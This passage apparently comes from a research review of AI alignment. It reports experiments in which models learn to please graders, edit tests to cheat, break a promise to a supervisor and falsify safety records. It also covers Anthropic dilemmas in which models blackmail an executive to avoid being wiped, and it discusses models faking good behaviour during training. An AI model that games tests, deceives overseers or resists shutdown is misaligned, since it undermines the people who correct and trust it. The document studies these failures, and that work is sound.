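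To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader and training had shifted the model towards users.

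They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than editing tests.

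### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiments used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the other party was users, leadership or the EU. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short exercises but weak or uncertain on some longer ones.

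Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. A model needs a particular editing tool to finish a task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
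|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In one case, the late checkpoint's reasoning included both that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It then made the promise and broke it. The effect also appeared in a second test, in which a model could complete its task only by falsifying safety records.

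The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the figure of 87% doesn't mean that they made it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

The grader gap might have grown because later checkpoints recalled the documents better. Their reasoning did mention the documents more often, even when it was equally long. Højmark and colleagues repeated their analysis of programming style using only the responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew, though this left very few responses from the early checkpoint. The trend also held when they compared responses of similar length and when they measured the gap in a different way.

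This is the most direct evidence so far against the broad form of Turner's objection, that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that care about reward. Turner's argument allows for such agents but gives no reason to expect them, and here the dependence on the grader grew during ordinary training. However, the evidence comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The researchers also assume that training on the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the models before and after that training on a broad range of other tasks.

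The experiment can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek approval to stop its developers from changing it. Both motives would produce the same gap while a grader is present, but the second gives a model no reason to behave well once graders lose their influence over it. A third possibility is that the model is trying to do what OpenAI wants, but mistakenly treats the grader as better evidence of that than statements from OpenAI's leadership, because OpenAI built the grader.

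### Learning what the tests accept

One proposed cause is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to predict its grader before the model starts to exploit it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models on programming problems graded by incomplete tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counted as equal to anything it was compared with.

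In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on complete tests, which were not used in training, peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. The researchers regularly showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the flawed tests and how it might exploit them. The model first improved at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests, and then at reasoning about loopholes, all before it cheated often. Its scores on these questions predicted later cheating better than its current rate of cheating did.

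When the researchers switched to rewards from the complete tests, cheating fell but the ability remained, and cheating quickly returned when they restored the flawed tests. Removing the associated patterns from the network's internal activity also reduced cheating. Beigi and colleagues stress that a model can use the same ability to satisfy both the tests and the task. The results therefore explain how a model becomes able to exploit a grader, but not why it does so.

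In one experiment, teaching a model a rule against cheating did not stop it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model in programming environments that rewarded cheating. On a set of tasks that no honest program could pass, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce their cheating. They cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training, but automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on programming tasks.

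### Permission to take the shortcut

Inoculation prompting means asking a model for the unwanted behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. In the inoculated version, each problem came with an instruction to write code that would work only on that test. When given new problems without the instruction, the inoculated model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples with no such instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than it had before training.

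This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the cheating. A model that follows instructions can match the examples without changing its default behavior. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the language C#, worked much worse.

The technique also helped with a false correlation like the one between length and correctness. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was favourable and every other review was neutral or worse. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience made it less likely to do so afterwards. With the best instruction, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the correlation.

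Developers have to know which shortcut to name to use this method, and small differences in wording can matter. When the researchers tried to prevent a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training were generally better at preventing it, which gives developers a rough way to choose an instruction.

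Wichers and colleagues trained models to imitate fixed examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried a similar prompt in an arithmetic environment where models could rewrite the file that checked their work. During training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters used the loophole almost every time with the prompt and almost never without it.

Testing a model without its training prompt can miss bad behaviour that other prompts bring out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant during training reduces this effect on standard tests. But a model trained this way still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one.

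Inoculation tries to break the link between flawed rewards in training and a model's behavior in ordinary use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead aims to keep a link between training and ordinary use by labeling evaluator quality, but so far only two deliberately small experiments support this approach.

Inoculation is also weak against reward-seeking, because the model learns what the grader will accept from a prompt that permits a shortcut. Without the prompt, a model that follows instructions would stop taking the shortcut, but so would a reward-seeking model that inferred the grader had become stricter. Researchers could distinguish the two by training an inoculated model on documents stating that graders reward the shortcut even when nobody asks for it, while users want honest work.

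## Does a language model's grasp of human judgement solve the problem?

Asked how to tidy an office, a current language model will advise against throwing away an invoice that has slid off a desk, even though nobody wrote that rule down for it. Researchers who worked on value identification before such models existed had to assume that designers would somehow supply these judgements. A model that already makes them might therefore seem to have solved much of the problem.

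Barnett (2023) made a case of this kind in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at MIRI, and all three replied.

### A value function that anyone can query

Barnett's argument has five steps:

1. Value identification asks for a function that gives the value of any outcome. In principle, someone could connect this function to a system that maximises whatever it is given.
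2. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. People have to be able to get the answers out and use them.
3. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can tell people which outcomes are good and bad almost as reliably as an average person. It also generally does what users mean, even when they word a request badly.
4. Developers will soon be able to ask a successor that handles images as well as text whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as an adequate value function. "Adequate" here means about as good as human judgement.
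5. MIRI's researchers had written that such a function would be hard to produce, so they should now think that alignment is easier than they used to.

Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected AI systems not to understand human values, though so many readers thought he did that a year later he blamed his own careless wording. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that value identification is completely solved.

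The argument mainly concerns two of the three tasks, stating and inferring an objective. "Whatever the model would call good" states an objective, and training on human writing has already done the inferring. If this approach worked, it would also make the third task, pursuing the objective, simpler. A commenter on Barnett's essay wrote, in a summary Barnett accepted, that human values are complex, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but that a line of code that calls GPT and asks what is good is a very short pointer to roughly the right thing.

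Another commenter objected that a short pointer helps only if it is short compared with the pointers to wrong goals. Suppose that in a crude model of the world, it takes 10,000 bits to describe the intended objective and 9,950 to describe "what people will approve of". In a much better model, the two descriptions might take only 60 bits and 10. Both are far shorter, but the gap is still 50 bits. Under the rule from the strawberry case, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, the wrong goal starts out about a quadrillion times more probable in both models.

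### What the three researchers replied

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because it makes what has to get into the AI's preferences large and easy to get wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which were never the main obstacle.

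Soares recalled a conversation from late 2021 or early 2022 in which researchers from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models struggled with ethical questions. He predicted that models would find these no harder than other questions, so he learned little from GPT-4's answers. He thinks the hard part is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a machine pursues them with great force. Knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre does little to help with that. He thinks people's verdicts on dilemmas don't contain everything that determines which futures they would find good, but he wasn't demanding that a model be a superhuman ethicist.

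Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such concepts either. Soares answered that they couldn't directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for instance by having the machine work out what people would want after long reflection. The result then depends heavily on whose reflection the machine uses. If it uses a language model's representation of a person, small flaws in how the model represents human reasoning could add up to a very different conclusion.

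Barnett also asked for something that people could do but language models would not be able to do by about 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with an indirect scheme of this kind. He expected it would not, though he thought the test was only loosely related to the ability in question.

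Bensinger asked what a queryable model adds, given that designers could always have asked a person. One commenter said more bluntly that a program can also be very short if it dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Others replied that the person on the phone would be far too slow and know almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could share the system's context and keep up with it. That is an advantage if the model has to check millions of decisions, but it doesn't make the model's answers any more accurate.

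### When something searches for the highest score

An invented example shows how a judge could be good enough for conversation and still fail Soares's test. Suppose a model's verdicts match people's considered judgement except on one plan in 100,000. Each of these plans is harmful, but the model gives it a perfect score, slightly above that of the best good plan. A system picks some number of plans at random and carries out the one the model scores highest.

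| Plans considered | Chance that the system picks a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. A user who asks it about a hundred plans will probably never see a mistake, but a system that searches a million will almost certainly act on one. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot acted on a similar mistake when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

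A second judge would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two models trained on the same human writing probably make many of the same mistakes. A judge that matches ordinary human opinion is also, at best, what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, so it would approve of the fake diamond whenever a person would.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand a function better than human judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky, when he called alignment lethally difficult, said he meant only getting an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not matching exact human values. In a later exchange, Barnett added that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that developers can use separate tools to help the judge. In the example, the judge's error rate would then fall as the search gets stronger. Keeping the risk at 0.1% in a search of a million plans would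 require a judge that is wrong about only one plan in a billion.

### The wish and the cauldron

Part of this dispute is about what MIRI's researchers used to believe, and each side can find support in the older texts.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be farther from its centre. The wish could come true in ways that leave her dead or badly burned. He wrote that a description of every judgement the wisher would make about such outcomes would be finite but not small. Barnett takes this to mean that the difficulty is in stating the wish, and that the standard to meet is one ordinary person's judgement. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example is meant to show how much information human values contain and isn't about an AI.

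The passage supports Barnett about the standard, because the judgements in it are the wisher's own. It also supports Yudkowsky, because it doesn't suggest that a machine would find those judgements hard to predict. GPT-4's success with human values doesn't refute the claim that those values are complex, because, as Bensinger observed, GPT-4 has learned many complicated things.

The cauldron example comes from a 2017 talk by Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this fairly realistic as fictional portrayals of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. He then said the two main pieces of work were designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions.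 Barnett reasonably concludes that Soares considered the first piece hard in its own right.

Bensinger replied that the example was about how hard it is to write down a ranking of outcomes that would lead a machine maximising it to fill the cauldron without doing serious damage. He said it was never about a broom that misunderstands the word "fill". A commenter answered that developers now train systems to do small, harmless tasks all the time and treat this as ordinary engineering. Both can be right, because systems trained this way don't obviously maximise any ranking of outcomes.

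Barnett cited two other texts, and one supports him better than the other. The first, Soares's paper on value learning, warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Bensinger pointed out that this sentence assumes the machine already has the model. The difficulty Soares described was keeping track of the person's preferences inside the machine as its picture of the world changed, which is close to the pointers problem. Bensinger also said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit value function an important part of alignment. Barnett answered with the second text, Arbital's page on fully updated deference, which says that a function from a physical description of the universe to people's true values would probably solve "the whole problem". That function is far more ambitious than GPT-4, but it is clearly a value function, and the page clearly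 treats it as important.

So the record supports both Barnett's claim that MIRI treated stating the objective as a separate difficulty and MIRI's claim that it never expected prediction to be the obstacle. Bensinger acknowledged, however, that he and Yudkowsky had been wrong about timing, because they had not foreseen that AI would become so good at language before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects that expecting this ability to come later is part of why they thought objectives would be so hard to specify, since an AI that learned to understand language only just before becoming superintelligent would do so too late to help anyone align it.

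Yudkowsky saw a small reason for optimism in the possibility that language models would be central to advanced AI, because sentences that people can read might then play an essential part in its thinking. He considered the opacity of deep learning a much bigger reason for pessimism. The reason for optimism has since weakened. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

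### From understanding to motivation

When Barnett restated his argument a year later, he relied more on how language models act than on how they answer questions. He wrote that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This behaviour is evidence about the third task, pursuing the objective, at least in ordinary use.

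Bensinger gave a reason to expect that an AI could understand human values without pursuing them. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an error about biology or psychology tends to spoil its predictions elsewhere. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the stars just as well as one that does. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee good values, and someone has to aim for them specifically.

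A commenter objected that in machine learning the designers choose what training penalises. If half of a model's training examples reward it for doing the right thing, training corrects bad behaviour just as it corrects false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes it can do so only if it first does what its programmers want. This AI would behave perfectly in training, so there would be no bad behaviour to correct.

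Something other than the training signal then has to determine which motive the model ends up with, and the concepts it learned early might matter. Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" from human text in the first stage of training, before developers start to shape their behaviour. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Carlsmith accepts that a model could know these concepts without being motivated by them. But he thinks that learning them so early makes it more likely that training will give the model motives based on them.

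This partly answers Soares's comparison with contraception. Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have made people want to maximise their genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Developers who want an honest model can at least start with one that has the concept of honesty.

Carlsmith also cites how easily fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. He complains that pessimists count each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard without counting the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. Still, he finds it plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be quite alien if people really understood how the models make decisions.

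### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

Experiments at Anthropic show that a model can understand a judgement without acting on it, and that some kinds of training narrow this gap. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email finds out that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, but then decided that their assigned goal was more important.

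*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The training data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
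|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The assistant resisted temptation in every example in both sets. To produce the better set, the researchers gave the model writing the examples an added instruction, such as one to oppose deception and work openly within the rules, and removed it before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many answers in the other set ignored the chance to misbehave. The difference remained when the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 examples.

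The advice conversations were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI, and the assistant only had to talk. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to those in the tests. The advice also produced the best overall score in a broader automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

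Advice was not enough by itself. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for it. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this part of the study doesn't separate their effects.

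The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from human writing about how AIs act, including a lot of science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they had learned a description of a character without fully adopting it.

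These results, which concern the third task, suggest that a model's understanding of human values can be made to influence its actions, and that explaining the values helps more than demonstrating the right choice. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. The demonstrations were consistent with both sets, just as the rewards in CoinRun were consistent with both reaching the coin and running to the end of the level. The documents determined which set each model learned.

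### How far the training carries

The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* covered three kinds of temptation, and none of them rewarded the model for giving in. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. This caution seems justified, because Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to cheat despite a constitution that forbade it. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise to a supervisor is another reason for caution, because its reasoning had included the fact that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty.

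Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in a piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His account is compatible with the earlier results, which came mainly from older and smaller models and showed that some training carries over further than other training. But it counts against treating those results as a general solution, because Anthropic had used the same techniques on every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and its researchers still found that character training often failed to carry over.

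Some people at Anthropic think well of current models' values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want after ideal reflection would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's opinion, but it goes against Soares's expectation that a model's flaws would add up to a much worse result. Hubinger is still very worried about future models.

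How much error is tolerable depends on what the values are for. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world if it optimised for them hard enough. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which depends most on it rejecting options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. He thinks an AI's aversion to such options could be reliable enough, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though specially designed pictures fool it.

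In the example with the harmful plans, this would be like asking the judge about a hundred ordinary plans instead of the best of a million. Barnett's human-level standard seems reasonable for that. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that also wants some distant outcome might look for the nearest plan that its principles don't rule out, in which case it would be searching for the judge's mistakes.
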